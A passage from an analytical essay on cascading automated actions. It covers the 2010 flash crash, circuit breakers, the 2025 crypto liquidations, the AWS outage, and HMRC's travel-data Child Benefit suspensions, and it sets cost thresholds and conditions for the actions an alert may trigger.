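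The value of g depends on how far a sale lowers the price and how much further selling a fall in price triggers. Suppose that selling $100 million of an asset lowers its price by 0.2%, and that every 1% fall forces holders to sell another $400 million. The first sale then triggers $80 million more, so g is 0.8 and total sales reach $500 million. If some buyers leave and the price effect grows by a fifth, to 0.24%, g rises to 0.96 and total sales grow fivefold, to $2.5 billion.

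Both factors tend to rise during a cascade, because buyers withdraw and the price reaches levels where many holders must sell at once. So an estimate of g based on a calm day is likely to be too low.

Stopping a cascade early can prevent much of the damage. At g = 0.8, the original sale and the first two rounds it triggers add up to 2.44 units, out of an eventual total of 5. Halting at that point prevents about half of the selling, provided the selling doesn't resume afterwards.

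### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and recovered nearly all of them in the next fifteen. The staffs of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated the crash and published a joint report that autumn.

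Prices had been falling all day on bad news from Europe. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time a fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against further falls. E-minis are futures contracts that track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The firm used a program that aimed to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time", according to the joint report.

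High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first. These firms avoid holding large positions, so they soon began selling too. In the 14 seconds before the pause that ended the fall, they were mostly reselling to one another. They traded more than 27,000 contracts in that time, about half of all trading, but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

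This reselling raised the trading volume, and a program tied to volume sells faster when volume rises. If each contract it sells leads to v contracts of trading in the next minute, it then sells 0.09 × v more. The value of g is 0.45 when v is 5, and exceeds 1 when v passes about 11. The order's fixed size limited the total sold, but the program finished within about 20 minutes, while the firm had earlier taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts.

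Meanwhile, buyers withdrew, and by about 2:45 the buy orders waiting in the E-mini market had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning. The price then fell 12.75 points in half a second on the sale of only 1,100 contracts. The last six points of that drop took five milliseconds and came from the sale of about 400 contracts under stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level.

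At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in E-minis for five seconds. Prices started to recover almost immediately after trading resumed, and by 3:08 they were nearly back to their earlier level.

Many shares were still falling when the futures began to recover. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) cites the consulting company Accenture, whose shares fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49 and were back at $39.51 a minute later. Many trading firms had set their systems to pause after unusually large price moves. Each pause protected the firm that made it but also removed a buyer from the market. Some of the remaining sell orders met placeholder bids of a penny, which nobody had expected to use.

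### The dispute over what caused it

CME Group (2010), the exchange's owner, objected to the attention on one seller. It calculated that the fund company accounted for less than 5% of sales during the steepest three and a half minutes and sold more than half of its contracts while the market was rising.

The order could have triggered the crash even though it made up a small share of sales. With g at 0.8, the original sale is only a fifth of the total. Contracts that fast traders passed back and forth also count towards the volume each time, which makes the fund company's share look smaller. But CME Group's figures show that the order can't explain the crash without other traders' reactions.

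Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *‘Flash Crash’*, studied those reactions using second-by-second trading records. The traders who normally buy from sellers and resell to buyers took on few of the unwanted contracts, which fits the theory that they can bear only limited risk. In slides for an earlier version of the research, *The Flash Crash*, the researchers concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash, because they traded as they had on the previous three days. Their ordinary behaviour could still have made it worse, since reselling quickly is harmless only while someone else is willing to hold the contracts.

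The CFTC (2015) later accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel to mislead other traders. It alleged that he had kept up close to $200 million of selling pressure for over two hours before the crash and so contributed to the conditions behind it. The next year Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud. According to the CFTC (2016), he also admitted manipulating the E-mini market on at least 12 days, including 6 May 2010.

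His admission doesn't settle what caused the crash. Aldrich and colleagues examined the full list of outstanding orders, millisecond by millisecond, and found that orders as far from the current price as his had little or no link to later price movements. They think it highly unlikely that he caused the crash, and that the large sell order is enough to explain it in that day's conditions. They can't rule out that some trading programs reacted to his orders, because nobody outside the firms knows how those programs worked.

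Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash* adds another possible factor. Traders normally keep prices in different markets aligned by buying in the cheaper market and selling in the more expensive one. This trading broke down shortly before the crash, so the fund company had to rely on buyers in a single market. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen estimates that this cost the company between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, but also writes that the true cause of the crash is still not understood.

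So the evidence for feedback is stronger than the evidence for any one trigger. This matters when choosing safeguards, because a limit on the feedback loop can work whatever triggers it, while a ban on spoofing or a check on large orders addresses only one possible trigger.

### False news and real trades

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. US share prices fell by about 1%, then recovered within minutes as denials spread.

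Programs that read the news probably placed some of the sell orders, but people who saw the Associated Press message and believed it also had reason to sell. Other programs may have sold only because prices were falling. We can't tell from the price movement alone how much each group contributed, though people often attribute the crash to the programs that read the news.

A false headline can also make prices rise. On 7 April 2025, with markets falling because of President Trump's new tariffs, a report spread that he was considering a 90-day pause for every country except China. It attributed this to his economic adviser Kevin Hassett, who had said no such thing in the television interview that seems to have been its origin. CNBC showed the headline on air, and Reuters published it on the strength of CNBC's report. The companies in the S&P 500 gained roughly $2 trillion in value within minutes,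 then lost most of it when the White House called the story fake. (Two days later Trump did announce a 90-day pause for most countries.)

The two news organisations looked like independent sources, but one was relying on the other. A trader who saw the headline and then a jump in the S&P 500 might also have taken the jump as a sign that better-informed people believed the news, but the buyers had seen only the same headline.

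### The crypto liquidations of 10 October 2025

Cryptocurrency exchanges let customers trade with borrowed money. A customer might deposit $1,000 as collateral and hold $10,000 worth of bitcoin. A 10% fall would wipe out the deposit, so the exchange's software sells the position before that happens. This forced sale, called a liquidation, protects the lender, but it also pushes the price down towards the level at which the software sells the next customer's position.

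The loop can also run through the collateral, which may itself be a cryptocurrency. If the exchange's price feed shows that the collateral has lost value, the software may sell a customer's position even if the position's own price hasn't moved.

On 10 October 2025, after Trump announced further tariffs on China, exchanges closed a record $19 billion of such positions, according to Bloomberg's *Binance Founder Zhao Denies Crypto Market Crash Accusations* (2026). That figure includes borrowed money, so customers' own losses were smaller. CoinGecko counted $6.93 billion of liquidations within 40 minutes and $3.21 billion within one minute, at 21:15 UTC. The 40-minute figure is about 36% of $19 billion, although CoinGecko describes it as about 70% of the total.

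Most of the later argument concerned Binance, the largest exchange, and three tokens that its customers used as collateral. USDe is designed to stay at one dollar. WBETH and BNSOL represent holdings of two other cryptocurrencies, ether and SOL, and normally trade close to their value. On Binance all three fell much further than the assets behind them. 1Token's *Binance Assets Depeg Amid Market Volatility* gives the lowest prices:

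| Token | Lowest price on Binance | What it is meant to follow |
|---|---|---|
| USDe | $0.65 | One dollar |
| WBETH | $430.65 | Ether, whose lowest price was $3,435 |
| BNSOL | $34.90 | SOL, whose lowest price was $168.79 |

(Prices for WBETH, BNSOL, ether and SOL are in USDT, a token worth about a dollar.)

Binance valued collateral at the prices on its own exchange. The Defiant's *Is Binance to Blame?* reports criticism that it should have used prices from larger markets elsewhere. Haseeb Qureshi, a partner at the investment firm Dragonfly, wrote that Binance had "started liquidating positions they shouldn’t have". He added that the exchange was too unstable for professional traders to move their holdings. Normally, when WBETH fell to an eighth of the price of ether, those traders would have bought it and resold it elsewhere, closing the gap.

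In its *Statement on Recent Market Volatility and Latest Developments in User Protection Measures*, Binance acknowledged brief technical failures in some parts of its platform after 21:18 UTC but denied that the three tokens had caused the wider crash. According to The Block's *Binance pays $283 million in compensation following Friday's depegs, covering user losses* (2025), the exchange's records show that the market reached its lowest point between 21:20 and 21:21, while the tokens lost their pegs severely only after 21:36.

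If the times are right, the tokens' collapse can't have caused the main fall. But Qureshi's complaint is about what happened to customers who used the tokens as collateral, so the times don't resolve it. The Block (2025) reports that Binance compensated these customers for liquidations between 21:36 and 22:16, paying the difference between the price at which it had sold their position and the market price at midnight. Binance paid $283 million within two days, and by January 2026 it had offered customers and businesses a total of around $600 million, according to Bloomberg.

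Star Xu, who runs the rival exchange OKX, says Binance encouraged dangerous borrowing by offering a 12% yield on USDe, since customers could borrow against the token to buy more of it. Binance disputes this, and its founder, Changpeng Zhao, called the claims that it was responsible for the crash "far-fetched". The available figures don't show how much of the $19 billion came from this kind of repeated borrowing.

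Binance then began valuing tokens such as WBETH by the rate at which they convert into the underlying coin (Oramas, 2025, *Binance Pays $283M to Users After Temporary Depeg*). A panic in the market for WBETH can no longer force a sale unless ether itself falls. Binance had announced this change days before the crash but hadn't yet put it into effect.

Binance added the redemption price to its USDe index, along with a soft price floor. The floor prevents liquidations when a low price reflects only a local disturbance. But if the assets behind USDe really lost their value, the floor would hide the loss, and Binance would go on lending against collateral worth less than its books showed.

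### Health checks that removed healthy machines

Cascades can also happen outside markets. One occurred on 20 October 2025 at AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, which published its own account in *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*.

The trouble started late the previous evening, Pacific time, when two copies of a program that updates internet addresses interfered with each other. One copy had checked that its instructions were newer than the ones in place, but it worked so slowly that the check was out of date by the time it acted. Together they erased the address of DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Engineers restored it by 2:25 a.m., but by then the delays had set off other problems.

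The first was a loop of retries. A program that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them and tried to reconnect to all of them at once. There were so many that attempts timed out before they finished, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. In the formula, g had reached 1. Engineers ended the loop by limiting incoming work and restarting some of the machines that ran the program.

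The second problem involved load balancers, which spread incoming traffic over many machines. A separate system regularly checks the health of those machines and removes any that fail. That morning, new machines were going into service before their network settings had arrived. Some health checks therefore failed even though the machines were healthy, then passed when repeated, so the system kept removing machines and putting them back.

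This switching put extra load on the health-check system and delayed its checks. The delays triggered an automatic failover, which moves traffic away from a whole group of data centres that appears to be failing. This took more working capacity out of service, and where the remaining machines couldn't handle the load, customers' connections failed. The health-check failures also led AWS to shut down machines behind Lambda, its service for running small programs, while it was struggling to start replacements.

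Failover makes sense if one group of data centres really has failed and the others have spare capacity, but it does harm when the checks are at fault. AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m., and at 9:36 engineers switched off automatic failover. The healthy machines returned to service, which ended the connection errors.

Another failure that night shows why a safeguard must allow for wrong answers as well as missing ones. AWS had designed its customer support site to bypass an account-checking system if that system stopped responding. The system kept responding, but with invalid data, so the site locked out legitimate customers.

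### Brakes on a cascade

Exchanges and network operators use several kinds of brake. Each acts at a different point in the loop, and each has its own weakness.

| Brake | What it does | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order limit | Caps the size of an order | The Chicago exchange's limits on order quantity | A large sale can go through as many small orders |
| Price band | Blocks trades too far from the recent price | "Limit up–limit down" for American shares | It also blocks moves that have a good reason |
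| Short pause | Stops one product for seconds or minutes | The five-second E-mini pause | Related products may keep falling |
| Market-wide circuit breaker | Halts all shares after a set fall in an index | The American halts at 7%, 13% and 20% | Traders may hurry to sell before the halt |
| Rate limit | Caps how much an automatic system can do before it must stop or slow down | AWS's planned limit on failover | It slows the right response to a real emergency |
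| Kill switch | Lets a person turn off the automatic action | AWS's engineers turning off failover | Someone has to notice the problem and decide |

CME Group reported that all its safeguards worked as designed on 6 May 2010, including its limits on order size. They didn't stop the 75,000-contract sale, because the program had split it into small orders. A limit on how fast one firm can sell might have stopped it. The firm could also have set a minimum price.

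AWS's kill switch worked, but only after more than two and a half hours. Failover stayed off until 2:09 p.m., which left customers without its protection against real failures. AWS is therefore adding a limit it calls a velocity control, which caps how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when failed health checks cause a failover. With this limit, a few failing machines can still go out of service automatically, but a faulty checker can't remove most of the healthy ones. Such a limit suits any chain in which a sudden flood of alerts is more likely to come from a faulty sensor than from a real disaster.

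The evidence for short pauses comes mainly from the five-second pause in 2010. CME Group says the pause led to the recovery by giving traders time to enter new orders, and Kirilenko's team has taken a similar view. The timing fits this explanation, but Aldrich and colleagues found another change shortly after the pause. During the crash, published reports of trades in SPY, a large fund that follows the S&P 500, had become increasingly delayed. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be labelled as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders may have returned because they could again tell old prices from new ones. The researchers call this idea preliminary, and the pause may have allowed the feed to recover. The two explanations are hard to separate with only one event.

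### The halts of 24 August 2015

After the 2010 crash, American regulators added circuit breakers for individual shares, then replaced them with price bands. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* explains that the bands prevent trades in a share after a large, sudden move in its price. If the price stays at the edge of its band, trading in that share pauses for at least five minutes.

These rules had their first severe test on 24 August 2015, when American shares opened sharply lower after a fall in Asian markets. There were 1,278 trading halts that day, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that hold a basket of shares and trade like a share. The affected products averaged more than three halts each, so for many of them the first pause didn't restore normal trading. Four-fifths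 of exchange-traded products had no halts.

A fund's price normally stays close to the value of the shares it holds because traders profit from any gap. That morning they often couldn't tell what the shares were worth, because many hadn't begun trading on the New York Stock Exchange, which opens shares partly by hand on volatile days. The late openings can't be the whole explanation, since a fund that follows the Nasdaq 100 also swung wildly although all Nasdaq shares had opened on time. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, found that the halts came about because trading surged while the traders who usually supply buy and sell offers withdrew, much the same combination as in 2010.

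The late openings also affected the market-wide circuit breaker. The SEC staff's research note, reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, explains that the breaker depends on the published S&P 500 index. The index used Friday's closing price for any share that had not yet opened on its main exchange, so it showed a fall of at most 5.2%, while the shares' actual trading prices implied a fall of 8%. The first threshold is 7%, so the breaker never triggered.

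A circuit breaker is an automatic action based on an alert, and here its source record was three days old. It is unclear whether that did any harm. SPY reached its low by 9:35 and was back above its opening price by 9:40, so a 15-minute halt would have covered the whole recovery.

The fund industry's trade body, ICI, argued in *Traders, Start Your Engines* that the new price-band rules had moderated the day's fall but failed to coordinate how exchanges reopened a share after a halt. Markets Media noted that halts sometimes made matters worse, because traders could see fewer prices and a share couldn't recover from a sharp drop. The SEC changed the rules in January 2017. According to the Federal Register's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of the Fifteenth Amendment* (2017), a pause now lasts until the share's main exchange has reopened it, so other exchanges can't restart trading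 first at their own prices.

### Selling ahead of a halt

A halt can also cause some of the selling it is meant to stop. Traders who expect the market to close soon have a reason to sell now if being unable to trade would get them into trouble. Economists call this the magnet effect, because the price seems drawn towards the threshold.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) shows how a circuit breaker can make the price fall that triggers it more likely, even if everyone behaves sensibly. In the model, one group of investors is more optimistic about the share price than the other. The optimists borrow to buy more shares, which is safe as long as they can sell when the price falls. They can't sell during a halt, so they must repay their loans before it begins. As the price nears the threshold for a halt, they start selling, and the price increasingly reflects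 the pessimists' lower valuation. This lowers the price further and makes it more volatile, so it is more likely to reach the threshold than it would be without a circuit breaker.

The effect is negligible when the price is far above the threshold, so regulators who choose a threshold by counting how often the market fell that far in the past will underestimate how often the breaker triggers.

In the model, circuit breakers also have the benefit of making the very largest daily price swings less likely. Because the model deliberately leaves out the problems that breakers are supposed to address, such as panic or missing information, it measures the costs of a halt better than the benefits. The published version (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) adds an analysis of market data, which supports the model's prediction that volatility and trading activity rise as a halt approaches.

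In January 2016 China introduced a circuit breaker that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On the breaker's first day, 4 January, the market fell 5%, and seven minutes after trading resumed the fall reached 7%. On 7 January the market hit both limits again, ending the session after half an hour, and the regulator suspended the rule that day.

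Chinese shares might have fallen just as far without the breaker, and studies of those four days disagree about whether there was a magnet effect. Wong, Kong and Li, in *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits*, describe the empirical evidence on the effect as scanty, since market-wide halts are so rare. Even so, setting the thresholds only two percentage points apart was probably a mistake, because after the first halt, anyone who feared being unable to sell for the rest of the day had a strong reason to sell quickly.

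The United States had a similar experience on 27 October 1997. A 350-point fall in the Dow, about 4.5%, stopped trading for half an hour. When trading resumed, prices fell to the next threshold within 24 minutes, and the market closed early. The market stabilised the next day. Regulators later set the thresholds as percentages instead of fixed numbers of points and placed them much further apart.

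A pause seems to help most when the reason for selling is temporary, such as a false headline, a broken price feed or a brief shortage of buyers, because the problem can disappear during the pause. When investors still want to sell after thinking it over, as in 1997, the pause mostly postpones the fall. In March 2020, as the coronavirus pandemic spread, the American breaker stopped trading on four days. Hui Chen, one of the economists behind the model, questioned in an interview with MIT Sloan whether so many halts were needed during "a major fundamental shock". An automatic breaker responds the same way to both situations because it measures only how far the price has fallen.

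## Which actions an alert may trigger alone

Circuit breakers and rate limits contain the damage once automatic action has started. Whoever connects two systems can also decide beforehand which actions an alert may trigger without other evidence. For example, a fraud flag may be enough to start an enquiry but not to freeze an account.

### The cost threshold

The decision depends on three quantities:

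- p, the chance that the alert is right (for a stream of similar alerts, their precision)
- C1, the cost of acting on a wrong alert
- C2, the cost of failing to act on a right one

Acting costs (1 − p) × C1 on average, and doing nothing costs p × C2. Acting is therefore cheaper when

p > C1/(C1 + C2)

Suppose that wrongly freezing a customer's account does 9 units of harm and leaving a fraudster's account open does 1. Freezing is then justified only if the chance that the alert is right is above 9/10, or 90%. A letter asking for an explanation might do an innocent customer only 0.2 units of harm. If it stopped the fraud just as well, sending it would be justified above 0.2/1.2, or about 17%. An alert that is right half the time would therefore justify the letter but not the freeze.

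A letter probably won't stop every fraud, but allowing for that raises the bar only a little. If a letter prevented 80% of the loss, C2 would be 0.8 and the bar would be 20%.

The bank should also compare the freeze with the letter, because it can write first and freeze the account later if it gets no good answer. C2 is then only the extra loss while the bank waits. A bank that compares the freeze with doing nothing will overestimate C2 and set the threshold for freezing too low.

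The rule adds up losses as if they all fell on one person. But an organisation that counts only its own losses will set C1 close to zero, because its mistakes mostly harm other people. Some harms also can't sensibly be weighed against benefits. Nobody can say how many recovered cars would make up for setting a police dog on an innocent driver, as happened in Toledo. If an action could cause harm like that, it is better to forbid taking it on an alert alone, whatever the alert's precision.

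### Child Benefit and the missing return flights

The United Kingdom's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants must normally live in the UK, but HMRC may have no contact with a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday, so payments to someone who has emigrated can continue for years. HMRC estimated that it lost £270 million to Child Benefit fraud and error in 2024-25, about 2% of spending on the benefit, and unreported moves abroad were a common cause.

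HMRC used Home Office data on international travel to find these cases. The National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, published the fullest account of what followed, *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error*, on 24 June 2026.

The Home Office compared lists of claimants with its passenger data and returned, as alerts, the names of people who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. The data came mainly from details that airlines submit before departure, so they included people who had booked a flight but never taken it. People also looked like emigrants if they flew out and came home by ferry, or if they left from Belfast, flew back to Dublin and drove across the border. The Home Office had advised HMRC that the data could only be a starting point for enquiries.

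HMRC ran a pilot from March to December 2024 with a random sample of 200,000 claimants, and investigated 4,183 matches. Experienced staff first looked up each matched claimant in the Pay As You Earn (PAYE) system, which employers use to report wages. A claimant who still had a UK job had probably not emigrated, and the check was independent because wage records don't depend on flight data. It cleared 527 people, whose payments continued.

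HMRC suspended payments to the other 3,656 at once and wrote to ask for proof that they lived in the UK. It found 2,245 of them (61%) ineligible, and saw this as support for suspending first. The remaining 1,411 were entitled to the payments HMRC had suspended. HMRC estimated that the pilot had prevented about £15 million in wrong payments, and that the full scheme would return £14 for every £1 spent, compared with the minimum of £3 the government normally expects.

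### The rollout without the employment check

The first full rollout began in August 2025 without the initial PAYE check. HMRC had planned to use experienced staff from another benefit, but they weren't available in time, and HMRC thought the check required too much judgement for the temporary staff who replaced them. At a working-level meeting in May, HMRC had moved the check to the end of the process, where it could no longer prevent a suspension.

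The remaining initial checks screened out people who had died or no longer received the benefit, for example, but did little to test whether a claimant still lived in the UK. HMRC told the National Audit Office that staff, not software, made each suspension. Without the PAYE check, though, staff had little evidence apart from the alert.

The letter to people who had travelled to the European Economic Area (the EU and three neighbouring countries) grew to 14 pages, with more than 70 questions. The Home Office also searched five years of travel data instead of one. HMRC hadn't planned this and noticed it only after the rollout had begun. The longer period made some absurd matches more likely, such as matches to absences that had ended before the child was born.

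HMRC opened about 2,000 enquiries in the first seven weeks, then thousands a week. Claimants had a month to reply, so HMRC expanded before it knew much about the results of the early letters. As calls from claimants increased, HMRC realised in mid-October that something was wrong. The following week it opened 5,240 enquiries, the most of any week. By the time it stopped at the end of October, it had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants.

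One of them had missed a flight because she was in intensive care with sepsis, according to The Detail's *HMRC deemed risk ‘remote’ before wrongly cutting child benefit for thousands*.

HMRC then ran a simpler version of the PAYE check on everyone whose payments it had stopped. By mid-November this had restored 5,327 people's payments automatically. HMRC also apologised, gave claimants four more weeks to reply, and let them confirm their eligibility by phone without documents.

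### Comparing the pilot with the rollout

The National Audit Office compared the two stages by counting every match that HMRC investigated, including those the PAYE check cleared.

| Outcome by April 2026 | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Confirmed eligible through an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
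| Cleared by the PAYE check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Still open | 0 | 628 (3%) |

Moving the check greatly affected how many eligible families lost payments, but by itself it shouldn't have changed the share of correct matches, which fell from 54% to 38%. Both percentages count the people the check cleared, whether before or after a suspension.

HMRC thinks the fall came from letting people confirm their eligibility by phone. The National Audit Office agrees that this probably lowered the standard of proof, so some of the 8,829 may not have been entitled to the benefit. The simpler PAYE check also gave claimants the benefit of the doubt, and the five-year search may have brought in worse matches. The results were also biased the other way, because HMRC ended payments to people who never replied and the long form may have deterred some who were entitled. So much changed at once that the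 two percentages can't show how much any one change mattered.

If HMRC had run the check before suspending payments, the 5,327 people it later cleared would have kept their money. They make up a little over a third of the 14,156 people found eligible by April. Most of the other eligible people would still have lost payments, because HMRC stopped the money before asking them anything.

### Why the published totals disagree

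The reported figures changed enough that they could give readers opposite impressions of the scheme. *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* (Dunton, 2026) reports that HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks, told MPs in January 2026 that 17,048 claimants (71%) had their payments back and 1,109 (just under 5%) were ineligible. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* gives the 17,000 figure alongside a slightly older count of 1,019 ineligible claimants (4.3%). In June, the National Audit Office announced that HMRC had suspended payments to "over 8000" eligible claimants.

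Part of the explanation is timing. In a letter of 2 September to Parliament's Treasury Committee, Marks (2026) gave corrected figures by month:

| Month | Confirmed eligible | Ineligible | Still open | Ineligible share of closed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2,500 | 600 | 20,800 | 19% |
| November | 10,800 | 1,000 | 12,000 | 8% |
| December | 12,800 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 8% |
| January 2026 | 13,100 | 5,000 | 5,700 | 27% |
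| February | 13,700 | 9,600 | 500 | 41% |
| July | 14,400 | 9,300 | 100 | 39% |

People who still lived in the UK could clear their names quickly. Those who had emigrated often didn't reply, and HMRC decided most of their cases in January and February. The 4.3% figure for ineligible claimants therefore dates from before HMRC had ruled on most of them.

The figure of 17,048 was also too high. The corrected figure for December is 12,800. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), a summary of an earlier letter from Marks, attributes the correction to recording errors. HMRC had included cases it had assessed but never opened.

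The "over 8000" appears to be the 8,829 people whose eligibility HMRC confirmed through an enquiry. It leaves out the 5,327 cleared by the late PAYE check, although they also lost their payments without warning. The best figure for eligible claimants who had their payments suspended is about 14,400, or roughly 60% of the total.

### Applying the threshold to Child Benefit

HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million, or about £6,300 for each of the roughly 9,500 ineligible claimants. That is a reasonable value for C2 when the choice is between opening an enquiry and doing nothing.

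Stopping Child Benefit a month earlier is worth far less. A month's payment for one child is about £117 at 2026-27 rates, and HMRC can try to recover it later. Suppose either action costs an eligible family £200 in time, worry and bank charges.

| Action | C1 | C2 | Bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open an enquiry | £200 | £6,300 | 3% |
| Suspend payments immediately instead of after a month | £200 | £117 | 63% |

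In the first rollout, 39% of alerts were right, which easily justified an enquiry but not an immediate suspension. In the pilot, 61% of claimants were ineligible after the PAYE check, still slightly too few to justify immediate suspension. The £200 is a guess, but the same calculation can show how low the harm would have to be. If 39% of alerts are right, immediate suspension is worthwhile only if wrongly stopping a family's money does less than about £75 of harm.

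The Detail found that HMRC's data protection assessment had called the risk of wrongly flagging families "remote" and "tolerable", and the severity of the harm "minimal". By then, the pilot had shown that 46% of matches were wrong. HMRC has since paid 51 claimants a total of £3,200 in compensation, about £63 each. These payments are a poor measure of the harm because HMRC offered compensation only to people who could show a loss or distress.

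According to The Detail, an internal HMRC report also argued that suspending payments had the effect of "prompting customers to contact us". That is a real benefit, but a warning that payments will stop in a month might have much the same effect.

An average can also hide groups for whom most alerts are wrong. Marks reports that 744 of the 826 claimants investigated in Northern Ireland were eligible, so only about 10% of those alerts were right. That is still above the 3% needed to justify an enquiry, but no plausible estimate of the costs would justify stopping payments.

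Jonathan Athow, a senior HMRC official, suggested to MPs that the pilot was too small to reveal the problem, because it probably included only 140 Northern Irish cases (Dunton reports the exchange). But if those matches were as poor as the later ones, about 126 of the 140 were wrong, and counting Northern Ireland separately would have made that obvious.

### Notice as a safeguard

HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026. It now runs the PAYE check first and gives claimants at least a month to reply before suspending payments. After a suspension, claimants have another month before HMRC makes a decision. HMRC also reduced the proof it asks for from four documents to two, added ferry and rail data, and excluded Northern Irish claimants who had travelled to Ireland. It began with 50 new enquiries a week, and a separate team checked how staff handled every case.

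Notice raises the precision of later suspensions because eligible people can prove their case first. Suppose 39 of 100 matched claimants are ineligible. If 90% of the eligible claimants prove their case within the month and 5% of the ineligible ones pass as eligible, about 37 ineligible and 6 eligible claimants remain. Suspending those who remain is then correct about 86% of the time, compared with 39% without notice.

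Marks reports that by 27 July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650, and that almost half of the closed cases were ineligible. He attributes the rise from 39% in the first rollout to the new process. The PAYE check alone could explain it, since removing the 5,327 people it cleared from the first rollout's closed cases would raise that rollout's ineligible share to about 51%. The share among the new enquiries may still rise as more of them close, because cases where people don't reply take longest to decide.

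HMRC had expected to save about £128 million in the first year and £366 million over five years. Because of the safeguards and the slower start, Marks now expects the total to fall below the roughly £350 million in the government's published estimate. HMRC proposes to make up some of the difference by searching further back in the travel data, with safeguards against opening enquiries into absences from before a claim began.

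Notice protects people only if it reaches them. Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system, MiDAS, to look for claims that didn't match employers' records and send the claimants a questionnaire. According to allegations summarised by a federal appeals court in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped using once they no longer claimed benefits. If claimants didn't answer within ten days, the system found them guilty of fraud. The state could then demand the money back, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount.

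The agency later reviewed its decisions and found that 85% of 40,195 fully automated fraud findings were wrong, as were 44% of another 22,589 in which staff had played some part. Silence is evidence against someone only if an innocent person would probably have answered, and someone who never saw the question would be silent whether guilty or innocent.

### When there is no time for notice

Some losses happen too fast for a letter to prevent them. Under a 2023 Italian law, owners of broadcasting rights can report illegal streams of live sport through a platform called Piracy Shield, and internet providers must block the reported addresses within 30 minutes. The short deadline makes sense because a football match lasts about two hours, and blocking its stream the next day achieves almost nothing.

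But C1 can be high as well, because many unrelated websites may share one numeric internet address. Blocking that address can affect them all, much as a complaint about one page took down the whole itch.io site. In October 2024 Piracy Shield blocked an address belonging to Google Drive, and for several hours people in Italy had trouble downloading their own files. *90th Minute* (2025), a measurement study of the scheme, found that it had affected hundreds of legitimate websites, a figure the study described as a minimum. Many illegal streamers had meanwhile moved to new addresses.

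When a system can't give notice before acting, it can take a narrower and shorter action instead. Before blocking an IP address, software could check within seconds whether other sites use it and, if they do, block only the stream's domain name. Ending the block when the match ends would keep most of the benefit and restore any wrongly blocked site the same evening.

Reversibility lowers C1 only if the reversal comes quickly. HMRC backdated eligible claimants' payments in full. It had completed 76% of their cases by mid-November and 93% by the end of December, but it couldn't tell the National Audit Office how long a family had waited on average. A family that missed the rent in October could still have a debt or a bank charge after the backdated payment arrived. An operator should test how long reversal takes, counting from the person's first phone call, before relying on it as a safeguard.

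### From logging to irreversible action

The table lists actions roughly in order of the harm they do when the alert is wrong. Operators still have to set the exact threshold for each action based on how much harm errors would do in their own setting.

| Action | Example | Evidence needed first | Also needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record the alert | Log a plate match | The alert alone | Limits on who can see it and for how long |
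| Look for more evidence | Search wage records | The alert alone | A search that could clear the person as well as implicate them |
| Ask the person | Send a letter allowing a month to reply | An alert precise enough to clear a low bar, after any quick checks | A short form, and staff to handle the replies |
| Impose a brief, narrow hold | Delay one payment for a day, or block one stream during a match | High precision measured on similar cases, and a loss that would grow during a delay | An automatic end, and a fast way to object |
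| Suspend until further notice | Stop a benefit or disable a domain | Independent evidence, or silence after a notice that reached the person | A tested way to restore the service and repay any losses |
| Make a finding against someone | End entitlement or impose a fraud penalty | Independent evidence about this person, weighed against their explanation | Written reasons, and an appeal before any penalty takes effect |
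| Do something nobody can undo | Arrest someone, stop a car at gunpoint or permanently delete records | Never the alert alone: a source record confirmed as current, and independent evidence | A person with the authority and information to refuse |

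## Whether a human check can stop a wrong action

HMRC's Child Benefit rollout and Roseville's plate readers both had a person between the alert and the action, but only Roseville's staff had something to check the alert against.

A check can stop a wrong action only if the reviewer has:

- the raw evidence, such as the photograph, and not just a summary of it
- enough time to look at it
- the authority to refuse, at no cost to themselves
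- some information that the machine didn't have
- a mix of right and wrong alerts, so that neither answer becomes a habit

### What happens when people see the machine's answer

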